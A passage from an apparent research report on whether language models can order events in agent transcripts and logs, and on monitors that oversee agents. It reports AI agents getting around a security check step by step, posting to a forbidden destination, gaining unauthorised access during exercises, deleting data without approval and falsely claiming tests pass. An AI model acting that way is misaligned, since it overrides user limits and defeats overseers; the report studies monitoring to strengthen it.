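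Another result suggests that length is only part of the difficulty. For the grid world, the researchers also supplied only the steps that contained the evidence, so there was no need to search, but accuracy was still just 46%. These questions needed about 11 pieces of evidence on average, so a model could easily find them all and still combine them wrongly.

### A memory that records causes

Zhao and colleagues also built their own memory system, AMA-Agent, which turns a run into a graph before anyone asks a question:

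1. A language model reads each action together with what the agent observed just before and after it. It notes the objects involved, their states, and which state led to which.
2. The system stores each state as a node and links causes to effects with arrows. The notes keep step numbers and copy commands, numbers and error messages word for word.
3. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the five nodes most similar to it, and the model judges whether they are enough.
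4. If they aren't, it follows the links to neighbouring nodes or writes a short program to search the run.

The table compares versions of this system, all using Qwen3-32B, with two simpler methods. Similarity search retrieves the passages that most resemble the question.

| Method | Recall | Causal inference | State updating | State abstraction | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Agent | 62 | 61 | 53 | 47 | 57 |
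| AMA-Agent without the graph | 48 | 48 | 36 | 35 | 43 |
| AMA-Agent without the extra search tools | 47 | 51 | 42 | 31 | 44 |
| Similarity search alone | 48 | 50 | 35 | 30 | 42 |
| The run itself in the prompt | 61 | 52 | 49 | 37 | 52 |

Removing the graph lowered the score by 14 points overall and by 17 on state updating. The graph without the search tools scored only two points higher than plain similarity search, and the tools without the graph only one point higher. Nearly all of the gain came from using the graph and the tools together, so the experiment doesn't show that a record of causes is enough by itself.

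AMA-Agent was practically no better at recall than putting the run in the prompt, even though the middle of the run was often missing from the prompt. It did better on questions about causes and on condensing long stretches of the run. Most other memory systems did much worse than the plain prompt. Mem0 scored 21%, and the best of the other systems scored 46%. Reading the actual transcript is therefore a strong option for an overseer whenever it fits in the context window.

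### Putting screenshots back in order

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse, so their transcripts consist largely of pictures. In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) tested whether models can tell the order of events from pictures alone. They recorded people doing 50 office tasks on Linux computers and took three screenshots, often minutes apart, from each of many stretches of work. The model receives each set of three in shuffled order, labelled A, B and C, and has to sort the screenshots from earliest to latest.

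In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording. The model has to mark it as unrelated and put the other two in order, without knowing whether a set contains a decoy. Each set therefore has 12 possible answers, so random guessing is right 8.3% of the time.

The screenshots must be shuffled because, if they always appeared in chronological order, a model could answer A, B, C for every set without a decoy and be right each time without looking at the pictures. With all six orders equally common, that answer is right for only a sixth of those sets.

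GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 tended to copy the order they were given. Of their wrong answers, 38 to 46% were A, B, C and fewer than 6% were C, B, A. For the stronger Gemini 3.6 Flash, A, B, C made up 13 to 17% of wrong answers, about what random errors would produce.

Here are the results for six of the eight models, each at the setting where it scored highest overall. Pairwise accuracy covers all sets, including the single pair in each set with a decoy.

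| Model | Whole answer right | Pairwise accuracy | Decoys identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 78.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.1% | 77.6% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 72.5% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 66.1% | 54.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.1% | 61.9% | 83.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.5% | 61.6% | 29.5% |

These scores are low for a task that involves ordering only three screenshots. The reviewers threw out sets with more than one defensible order, so ambiguity shouldn't explain many of the errors. Gemini's errors also weren't mostly near misses. If it had only swapped neighbouring screenshots, its pairwise accuracy would have been about 86%. The actual figure is much closer to the 77% or so that random wrong orders would give.

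Recognising which screenshots belong to a task was a separate skill from ordering them. With the task instruction and a high reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 identified 102 of the 105 decoys, but it ordered the remaining two screenshots correctly in only 54 of those 102 cases (53%), close to the 50% expected from guessing. Across all models, adding the instruction raised decoy identification by 6.9 points and lowered accuracy on sets without a decoy by 2.2 points. More reasoning made little difference.

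The strongest models had particular trouble when instructions or circumstances changed partway through a task, as with a late cancellation. Gemini got 48% of those sets right without the instruction. One reason may be that a screenshot doesn't show everything about a computer's state. For example, a saved and an unsaved document may differ by a single character in the title bar.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether a model can identify an action from screenshots taken just before and after it. Gemini recognised clicks almost perfectly but recovered the exact keys of only 46% of keyboard commands. An overseer who sees only screenshots could therefore miss that a file was saved or a line deleted, which is a good reason to record the agent's actions as text.

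Reporting events in the order they appear in the text is usually harmless with a single agent's transcript, but it is risky with logs from several machines, where that order may be wrong.

### When clocks disagree

Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how intrusion detection systems handle time, point out that a timestamp may show when an event happened, by the clock of the machine that recorded it, or when the record reached a central collector. Records can arrive late, so sorting by arrival time can reverse two events even when every clock is right.

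Clock drift limits what timestamps can prove, but a known limit on the error still settles some cases. Suppose that machine 1's clock is off by at most δ₁ and machine 2's by at most δ₂. An event at time t₁ on machine 1 certainly came before an event at time t₂ on machine 2 only if

t₂ − t₁ > δ₁ + δ₂

The chat server recorded the user's approval at 10:04:10, and the database recorded the deletion at 10:04:12. If each clock can be off by two seconds, either event could have come first, because the timestamps would have to differ by more than four seconds to settle the order. An overseer shouldn't answer confidently here, even if its answer happens to be correct.

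Errors of this size are realistic. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock. That figure is old, but none of the current detection systems surveyed that trace how processes and files affect each other specifies a limit on clock error. A constant error at least preserves the order of events within each machine.

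If the clocks agree, no language model is needed to sort the entries. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a system that keeps a separate log for each processor core, and shows that sorting by time and then by core recovers the order of related events, provided that the clocks are synchronised and each core's log is in order. A model could help in cases that sorting can't settle, for instance by detecting that a reply has an earlier timestamp than the request it answers.

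### Rebuilding an attack from security logs

Few tests measure how well models reconstruct a timeline from machine logs. The 2025 review *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* calls the lack of standard evaluations a critical gap. Several benchmarks have since tested models on security logs, but many score only whether the model finds the attack. For example, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compares the output of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller models with labels of malicious activity.

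*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of order. It has 69 cases with 849 attack steps, drawn from Linux, Windows and cloud logs. The cases cover 23 attacks, each in three versions: one with only the relevant records, one with some unrelated activity mixed in, and one with a wider slice of the raw logs. An agent searches the records for up to 15 turns, then submits the attacker's actions in order and cites the records that support each one. The ordering score is pairwise accuracy over the steps the agent found, so it largely separates order errors from search failures.

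These are the results for attacks with at least 16 steps.

| Model | Steps with evidence found, relevant records only | Steps with evidence found, raw logs | Pairwise accuracy, relevant records only | Pairwise accuracy, raw logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 72% | 90% | 93% |
| GLM-5.2, with reasoning | 97% | 77% | 85% | 90% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78% | 52% | 82% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89% | 53% | 84% | 76% |
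| Llama 4 Scout | 91% | 65% | 60% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86% | 57% | 73% | 65% |

Each figure is an average over only five cases, so small differences aren't meaningful. But every model found much less of the attack in the raw logs. The best models ordered the events they did find about as well as before, so noise seems to make events harder to find but not to order.

Even so, the best configuration got only 39.6% of all the steps right. Liu and colleagues sorted the failed steps by the first thing that went wrong, and found that larger models more often failed at ordering evidence they had already found. They conclude that ordering is the main bottleneck for larger models, but this depends heavily on how they count failures. A step fails if the agent saw none of its evidence, didn't cite all the evidence it saw, or put the step in the wrong order relative to any other step. Suppose an agent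 finds all 20 steps of an attack but moves the last one to the front. It still orders 90% of the pairs of steps correctly, but all 20 steps count as misordered. Many steps can therefore count as ordering failures even when an agent puts nearly all pairs in the right order.

GPT-5.5 made a smaller error of this kind on an attack that began with a malicious email. It found all nine steps and put 34 of 36 pairs in the reference order. It differed only in placing password spraying (trying common passwords on many accounts) before two suspicious sign-ins instead of after them, which made three of the nine steps count as misordered. But the reference follows the order of the security alerts, which can come some time after the activity itself. Attackers normally guess a password before they sign in with it, so GPT-5.5 may well have given the actual order of the attack.

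The agent's design also mattered. In a test on 12 cases, GLM-5.2 ordered 76% of pairs correctly when it could only search the records. It ordered 94% correctly with software that also kept a running draft account of the attack and checked it against the evidence.

*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a second benchmark, with 450 cases that average 531,000 characters of logs. Agents have to draw a graph of the attack in each case, and a model grades it. One score ignores the order of events, and a stricter one requires the right sequence and causes. The researchers tested 11 agent designs with three models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. The strict score was 5 to 22 points lower than the loose one, typically about 15, and the best strict score was 65 out of 100.

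That gap doesn't measure how often the order is wrong, because the attack has a single step in 318 of the 450 cases, leaving little or nothing to put in order, and the strict score also penalises wrong causes. In one case, a program opened a command shell, which then ran two separate commands. An agent using GPT-5.6 Terra put the two commands in the right order but drew the second as a consequence of the first, so a strict grader should reject its graph.

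Neither benchmark tests what happens when clocks disagree, and Liu and colleagues convert all timestamps to a common format before the model receives them. Nobody seems to have published such a test for ordinary server failures either. Building one wouldn't be hard. A researcher could take a log with a known order, shift one machine's clock by a few seconds or minutes, and ask the model which event came first. Sometimes the right answer would be that the order can't be determined from the log, and a good test would give credit for that.

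## Step labels, tools and training that help recover order

Language models track where events occur in a long text only roughly, and they are least reliable when the events are close together. Step numbers and timestamps are a better guide to order because a model can look up two entries and compare their numbers, and software can do the comparison without error. A reasoning budget probably also helps, since it lets the model write the numbers down before it answers.

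### Times and step numbers

In *Time Tells*, Sun, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how far models rely on explicit dates. They gave each model four sentences from a Wikipedia-style biography and asked for their chronological order. They left all the dates intact in 30 passages and rewrote some dates in relative terms, such as "eight years later", in 70 others. They then hid one year in every passage and asked again. The figures below are the percentages of answers with the whole order right.

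| Reader | Dates intact | Some dates relative | Dates intact, one year hidden | Some dates relative, one year hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 63 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 63 | 59 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Three human annotators | 56 each | 30 to 42 | not tested | not tested |

DeepSeek-Reasoner and QwQ-32B, which reason in writing before they answer, did almost as well with relative dates as with absolute ones, but GPT-4 and the annotators did much worse. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different passages, but it supports putting a full timestamp on every log entry so that the reader doesn't have to add up intervals.

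Hiding a single year made every model fail almost completely, and Sun and colleagues conclude that models depend heavily on explicit times. The drop is too large for that to be the whole explanation. A model that ordered the three dated sentences correctly and placed the fourth at random would get the whole order right a quarter of the time, and its average tau would be 0.58. The models' tau was about 0, the same as for random answers, so they apparently failed to order the dated sentences too.

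Flaws in the test may partly explain the poor results. Models must answer with a list of sentence numbers, but in the prompt that Sun and colleagues print, only the worked example has numbered sentences. Two of the four test sentences also share the year 1961, so more than one order is defensible. The results with a hidden year are therefore weak evidence about how well models can infer a missing date.

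Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of the same transcripts with and without step numbers. The closest result is that GPT-4o got better at finding the faulty step after two changes, one of which was numbering the steps. Numbers should help most with adjacent events. Once a model has found the deletion of table B at step 10 and its approval at step 11, it only has to compare the numbers to see that the deletion came first. The numbers don't help it find those entries or decide whether either was a mistake.

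Step numbers show the order of events only if each number is unique. In the format that *RecordRoute* (2026) uses for failed runs, several entries can share a number when more than one agent acts in the same round. An entry's position in the list doesn't show the order of steps that agents took in parallel either.

Some memory systems store order as links between events. *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Logan, 2026) compares such a system with one that searches by similarity and gives more weight to recent entries. Of 30 questions about what else had happened around a certain event, the system with links did better on 13, worse on one and equally well on two, and both systems failed on the other 14. Logan doesn't disclose the details of the system with links, and GPT-4o judged the answers, so the result is only weak evidence that explicit links help.

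### Searching transcripts as files

A coding agent can treat a transcript as a set of files. It can search for every approval, print the lines around each one, or write a short program that lists all deletions by step number. The model then reads only a few exact passages, so it doesn't need the whole record in its context window.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on records of agents that worked on websites, including a shop, a forum and an office system. People wrote 451 questions about what an experienced colleague would know from those runs. Some concern "dynamic" facts, meaning how an action changed the site. These come closest to testing order, but the benchmark has no separate score for order.

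In a preliminary test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini only the runs that contained the answer.

| What the model received | Reasoning setting | All questions | Dynamic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runs | medium | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| The right runs, in the prompt | medium | 65.3% | 69.6% |
| Excerpts around the evidence, plus notes, in the prompt | medium | 86.3% | 84.3% |
| The right runs as files, searched through OpenAI's Codex | extra high | 89.7% | 94.7% |

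Searching files beat direct prompting by 24 points, but the comparison isn't well controlled, because the model had a higher reasoning setting when it used Codex and some runs were too long for its context window when they were in the prompt. As the third row shows, adding well-chosen excerpts to an ordinary prompt gained 21 of those 24 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving the model the right passages. On dynamic questions, Codex was still ten points ahead of the excerpts, which may reflect the extra reasoning or the ability to go back and check.

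The main test is much harder. The answer is somewhere in a collection of either 100 runs (about 25 million tokens) or roughly 500 runs (about 115 million tokens). A memory system reads the runs before it receives the question, then returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers from that evidence.

| Memory system | Correct, 100 runs | Correct, about 500 runs | Seconds per question |
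|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search over excerpts and notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26 to 27 |
| Codex | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177 to 186 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108 to 140 |

Wu and colleagues built both AgentRunbook systems. AgentRunbook-C is Codex with written instructions, an index of the runs and a script for common searches. On the larger collection, it answered only about six more questions correctly than plain Codex. The file-based systems also used a stronger model to search, GPT-5.4-mini instead of Qwen3.5-9B, so files alone don't explain their lead over the other two systems.

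AgentRunbook-R instead searches three stores, one of which describes what each action changed. Removing that store lowered accuracy on dynamic questions from 61.4% to 49.6% in the larger collection, but only from 58.3% to 55.9% in the smaller one. Recording changes therefore seems useful, as with the memory that stores causes and effects as a graph.

The main drawback of searching files is the time it takes. At 108 seconds each, twenty questions asked one after another would take 36 minutes. That may be acceptable when investigating a serious incident, but it is too slow for an overseer that has to approve each action before the agent continues.

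### Letting a program check the rule

Some rules about order are simple enough for a program to check. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. The rule that a table needs approval before deletion can be written

G(delete(x) → O approve(x))

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", and O means "at this step or an earlier one". So whenever the agent deletes table x, an approval for x must have occurred at that step or an earlier one.

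A program can check this rule in a single pass over a list of labelled events. It adds each approved table to a set and, at each deletion, checks whether the table is in that set. In the twelve-step run, it would do the following.

| Step | Labelled event | Approved so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | approve(A) | A | |
| 6 | delete(A) | A | allowed |
| 10 | delete(B) | A | violation |
| 11 | approve(B) | A, B | |

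The claim about the tests needs one more operator, S, for "since":

G(claim_pass → (¬edit S pass))

The agent may claim that the tests pass only if they passed at an earlier step and there have been no edits since. The tests passed at step 8, but the agent edited the script at step 9, so its claim at step 12 breaks the rule. The program checks both rules without making order errors, however long the run is.

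Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which applies rules of this kind while an agent works. In one example, a customer-service agent may open an order only after looking up the customer, and the customer must own that order. Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas. Before each tool call, a solver checks whether adding the call to the record would break a rule. If it would, the model has to generate a different call.

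On simulated retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised conformance to the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The two models also completed more tasks within the rules, by 3.4 and 4.5 points respectively. The 100% conformance is nearly guaranteed, since Agent-C blocks any call that breaks a written rule. The comparison with DynaGuard, a language model that checks the agent's output against the policy, is more informative about overseers. Open models averaged 37.8% conformance with no guard, 73.8% with DynaGuard and 100% with Agent-C. In one case, DynaGuard let an agent open a customer's order before confirming who the customer was.

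Agent-C has an easier job than an overseer because all its events are tool calls, which already have a name and arguments. In the twelve-step run, the deletions are tool calls but the approvals are messages from a person. A model has to read a message such as "yes, go ahead with that one" and decide which table it refers to. The program then treats that label as a fact, and different labelling mistakes have different effects:

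- If the model misses an approval, the program raises a false alarm.
- If it misses a deletion, the program never checks it.
- If it labels the approval at step 5 as covering both tables, the program wrongly clears the deletion at step 10.

Small error rates add up here too. If a model misses 1% of approvals at random, a run with 100 properly approved deletions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

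The check can fail if clocks are wrong, even when every label is right. If the program sorts events from two machines by time, a chat server whose clock is a few seconds behind can make a late approval seem to come before the deletion, and the program would wrongly clear the agent. A safer program would return "can't tell" whenever the possible clock error is large enough to have reversed the order. The rule should also use the time the agent received the approval, not the time the user sent it.

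Nobody seems to have measured how often such a check is correct when a model supplies the labels or the clocks disagree. For now, the perfect scores apply only to events that software can label without a model.

### Training with a reward for order

Developers can also try to improve the model itself. Amplifying one model's internal time signal made it somewhat better at ordering passages, and training might have a similar effect without direct changes to the model's internal activity.

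Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, trained models on long texts with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a question several times and training makes the better answers more likely. One of their nine types of task gives the model parts of a text in shuffled order and asks for the right sequence. The reward r is pairwise accuracy. Training compares each answer with the model's other attempts at the same question:

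A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the attempts' rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose a model tries four times to put five parts in order. The five parts form ten pairs, and the attempts get 9, 7, 6 and 6 pairs right. The rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, so the advantage A is about 1.4 for the best attempt, 0 for the second and −0.7 for the other two. If only an exact match earned a reward, all four attempts would get zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a sensible reward for long sequences, which a model rarely gets entirely right.

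Lv and colleagues report no test of event order, so it is unknown whether this reward improved ordering. Only 180 of the 22,965 training questions used it, and some of those ask the model to sort words by how often they occur, not by time. The smaller model trained on a random sample of 8,000 questions, which would contain about 63 of the 180.

In the closest test the researchers report, a model must return a particular one of several near-identical answers from a long conversation. The score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 38.4 to 67.5, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 41.6 to 81.6. These large gains probably didn't come from the ordering questions. The smaller model scored only 40.7 with an earlier version of the training data, and its score jumped after the researchers added questions that require combining several facts or remembering earlier context.

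The gains also shrank on longer inputs. The larger model's score rose only from 3.7 to 9.1 on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer small model without this training, scored 96.1 on the standard test, so developers have found better ways to teach this skill. To find out what the pairwise reward contributes, someone would have to train the same model with and without the ordering questions and then test it on event order.

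### What compaction removes

Compaction can undermine all these aids because a summary can drop the times, step numbers and events themselves. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on running agents with very long histories, points out that two different histories can have the same summary, and a model that sees only the summary can't tell them apart. For example, "the user approved deleting table B, and the agent deleted it" would be a natural summary whether the approval came before or after the deletion.

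The model also has to write the summary before any later questions arrive. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that each new round compacts the output of the last one, so it can only lose more information. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps tossing coins. If the summary has a fixed maximum size, the agent must eventually lose the results of some tosses.

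Saving space is a weak reason to leave the order of events out of a summary. Specifying one of the 200! possible orders of 200 events takes about 1,245 bits, or 156 bytes, which is far less than the descriptions of the events take. If a summary already mentions an event, adding its step number makes the summary only slightly longer.

Summaries often leave out dates and times unless the prompt asks for them. Kyrkewood (2026), in *The Sleeping Agent*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 summarise parts of ten long conversations between people, with instructions to keep facts, causes, decisions and plans. The summaries kept only 3% of the dates and other time expressions word for word. Adding one sentence that told the model to preserve them raised this to 62%. A second model's accuracy on questions about when something happened rose from 15.6% to 47.0%, while the share of names kept hardly changed.

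The better prompt didn't recover everything. On the two conversations where Kyrkewood also supplied the full text, the model answered 74.5% of the "when" questions correctly from the full text, compared with 59.5% and 44.0% from the improved summaries. This tests dates in chats rather than the order of events in agent transcripts, but it shows that summaries can lose times and that a careless prompt causes much of the loss.

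Agents can also lose track of an instruction that one step must come before another. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. After about 100,000 tokens, the software compacted the history, and a scripted user message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted emails without approval in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards.

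The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions, compared with 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept the instruction. Repeating the instruction right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. An overseer that read only a summary without the instruction could not know that the deletions needed approval.

In a larger test with 15 different instructions, the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% by having a separate program extract the user's instructions and attach them to the summary. A program could do the same for approvals and their step numbers, though nobody seems to have tried it.

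The length of the history is only part of the problem. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), agents that searched for information did worse after later compactions, when there was more history to summarise, while coding agents did better. One likely reason is that a coding agent's work remains in its files. But those files usually don't record the order of events. For example, a finished script shows what the agent wrote, but not whether it ran the tests before or after the last edit.

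Compaction can still help the agent that is doing the work. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), it raised GPT-5.4's score on one data-analysis test by 6.4 points, but in one group of weaker agents, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%. It is hard to predict when compaction will do harm. In *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) analysed a public dataset of 590 compaction points, each replayed with and without the summary, with a record of the calls that failed or repeated an earlier one. Their best simple rule for postponing compaction avoided only 21% of the harmful cases.

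An overseer can check the agent's summary against the full transcript. *You don't need long context* distinguishes information that a model needs in its context window from information that it can look up. The harness can compact what the agent reads and save the transcript, with its times and step numbers, to a file that the overseer can search.

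## What order errors mean for models that oversee agents

Developers already use overseers to decide whether an agent may take an action and to pick out finished runs for people to read. In either role, an order error can let a forbidden action through or cast suspicion on an agent that did nothing wrong.

### How developers review agent runs now

Some overseers judge an action before it happens. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has had one switched on by default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each potentially risky action. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions.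 The remaining text is enough to check whether an approval came before a deletion, but not whether the tests passed after the last edit, because the test results have been removed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI built it after an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, got around a security check by taking a series of steps that could each look acceptable. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

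Other overseers read transcripts after the fact. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has extended this kind of review to most of its internal agent use. According to a summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on the blog ai.rud.is (2026), one monitor reads both the agent's input and its output, and eventually receives roughly half of the text from the company's agents. Another reads only the output, so it would usually be unable to tell whether the user had approved an action beforehand. After further filtering, about 50 runs a week go to human reviewers.

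Outsiders can't tell how well AI companies monitor their internal agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about offline monitoring of these agents. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filtering. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Neither company seems to have published an error rate for verdicts that depend on the order of events.

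### Which verdicts depend on order

Many of an overseer's verdicts depend on when things happened, although some problems are clear from a single step, such as an agent posting a customer's password on a public website.

| Question for the overseer | What it must establish |
|---|---|
| Did the agent publish a password? | Nothing about order |
| Did the agent have permission? | Whether approval for this action came before it |
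| Do the tests support the agent's claim? | Whether they passed after the last edit |
| Did the agent follow its instructions? | Which instructions were in force when it acted |
| What caused the failure? | Which of several mistakes came first |

*AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, already produces a check of this kind for customer-service agents. The agent must explain any change to a user's order, and the user must then confirm the change before the agent makes it. A model decides whether this happened, so the verdict depends on the model putting the explanation, the confirmation and the change in the right sequence.

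An overseer may be unable to tell from an action alone that the order of events matters. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to send a file called report.csv. Whether that is allowed depends on what the agent put in the file earlier, which an overseer that saw only the request could not know.

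Knowing the order of instructions isn't always enough to determine which one was in force. OpenAI told its long-running model to post results only to Slack, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for posting them to GitHub, and the model posted them there. An overseer should call this a violation whichever instruction the model read last, because a benchmark's general instructions don't cancel a restriction set by the people running the model.

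In the twelve-step run, the same kind of order error can produce either a false alarm or a miss.

| Events | Actual order | What happens if the overseer reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and deletion of table A | Approval at 5, deletion at 6 | False alarm: the deletion seems unauthorised |
| Test result and edit | Result at 8, edit at 9 | Miss: the tests seem to cover the final script |
| Deletion and approval of table B | Deletion at 10, approval at 11 | Miss: the deletion seems authorised |
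| Instruction to ask first and deletion of table B | Instruction at 2, deletion at 10 | Miss: the rule seems to have come too late to apply |

When the order of two events determines whether an agent behaved properly, a model that reverses them will mistake good conduct for bad or bad conduct for good. If agents usually behave properly, most of these errors will be false alarms. Three of the four pairs in the table are adjacent events, which are the hardest to order.

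An overseer can make two order errors and still reach the right verdict. Suppose it reverses the order of approval and deletion for both tables. It correctly flags the run, but it wrongly reports that the agent deleted table A without permission and had permission to delete table B. It also names step 6 instead of step 10 as the first breach of the user's instruction. A benchmark that scored only whether the overseer flagged the run would mark this as correct, but a user who relied on the explanation might restore the wrong table.

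### Two hundred false alarms for ten violations

Suppose an overseer reads 10,000 transcripts, and in ten of them the agent really did something in a forbidden order. To keep the calculation simple, assume that:

- each verdict depends on the order of exactly one pair of events
- the overseer always finds both events but reverses them 2% of the time, whether or not the agent behaved properly
- its errors are independent, and it makes no other kind of mistake

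The overseer then flags 9.8 of the ten violations on average. It also flags 2% of the 9,990 proper runs, or about 200. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 9.8 out of 209.6, or 4.7%.

In general, if a share π of transcripts contains a violation and the overseer reverses the pair with probability e, then

precision = π(1 − e) / (π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e)

With the same ten violations, precision depends very strongly on the error rate.

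| Error rate on the pair | False alarms | Violations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 9.8 | 4.7% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 9.95 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.99 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10.0 | 91% |

If one transcript in a thousand contains a violation, an overseer that is 98% accurate on both good and bad runs would be wrong in about 19 of every 20 flags. The same overseer would look excellent on a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad runs, where 98% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct when violations are this rare, its error rate would also have to be one in a thousand.

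Serious violations may be much rarer than one in a thousand. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity, or one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The first scan deliberately flagged any sign of internet access, so these flags weren't order errors. But at this scale, even a low false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real incidents.

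False alarms also use up people's attention. A team that reads 50 runs a week would take about a month to read the 210 flagged runs in the example. Reviewers who see 20 false alarms for every real violation may also start to dismiss the real ones. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

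A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose another overseer, also with a 2% error rate, reads the 210 flagged transcripts. About four false alarms and 9.6 real violations remain flagged, so precision rises to 71%. But if the first overseer reversed two events because another entry looked almost the same, a similar model may well make the same mistake.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) found that repeated readings by the same model can share errors. A model judged each simulated customer-service run three times, and the majority verdict was used. That verdict missed 42 of the 50 replies that contained an invented promise, and in 32 of those 42, the model did not flag the run in any of its three readings. A program that compares step numbers would be a more independent check than another reading by the same model, though it could still give a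 wrong result if an event were mislabelled.

### The case that order errors are fading

Models have become much better at tasks that depend on order. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes when they had to tell a record's current value from its old ones, and GPT-6 Astra rarely confuses identical requests in a very long conversation. If this progress continues, order errors may soon be too rare to matter for most overseers.

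There is also evidence that long sessions needn't weaken an overseer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve an agent's commands during coding tasks. In each session, Anthropic's research vendor replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's didn't change with session length.

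This is good evidence that the classifier doesn't tire as people do. But it only had to judge a single command, not find the dangerous action in a finished record. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the result is little evidence of how well it would judge harmless-looking commands that are wrong only because the approval came too late.

Researchers found in May 2026 that current models used as monitors miss more harmful actions in longer transcripts, so better reasoning hasn't yet made long records as easy to monitor as short ones. The finding doesn't show that the models confuse the order of events, because a monitor can also miss an action by overlooking it.

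The tests behind the perfect scores are also too small to show that a model is reliable enough to oversee agents. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got 36 out of 36 right, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for their error rates is still almost 10%. If one transcript in a thousand contains a violation, an overseer needs an error rate of 0.1% just for about half of its flags to be correct. A tester would need about 3,700 runs without an error to bring the upper end of the interval down to 0.1%.

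### Small error rates in long records

The calculation above allowed each transcript only one pair of events that mattered. A real run may have many, since every edit, deletion and payment can depend on something that came before it. If an overseer checks n pairs and wrongly flags each proper one with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm in a proper run is

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

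*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) uses this formula for a guard that checks every tool call in a set of multi-agent runs that average about 15 calls each. If all 15 calls depended on order and the error rate were 2%, the overseer would raise a false alarm in 26% of proper runs. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, that means about 2,600 false alarms, and precision falls to 0.4%. This case is deliberately pessimistic, because many calls don't depend on any earlier event and errors may cluster within runs.

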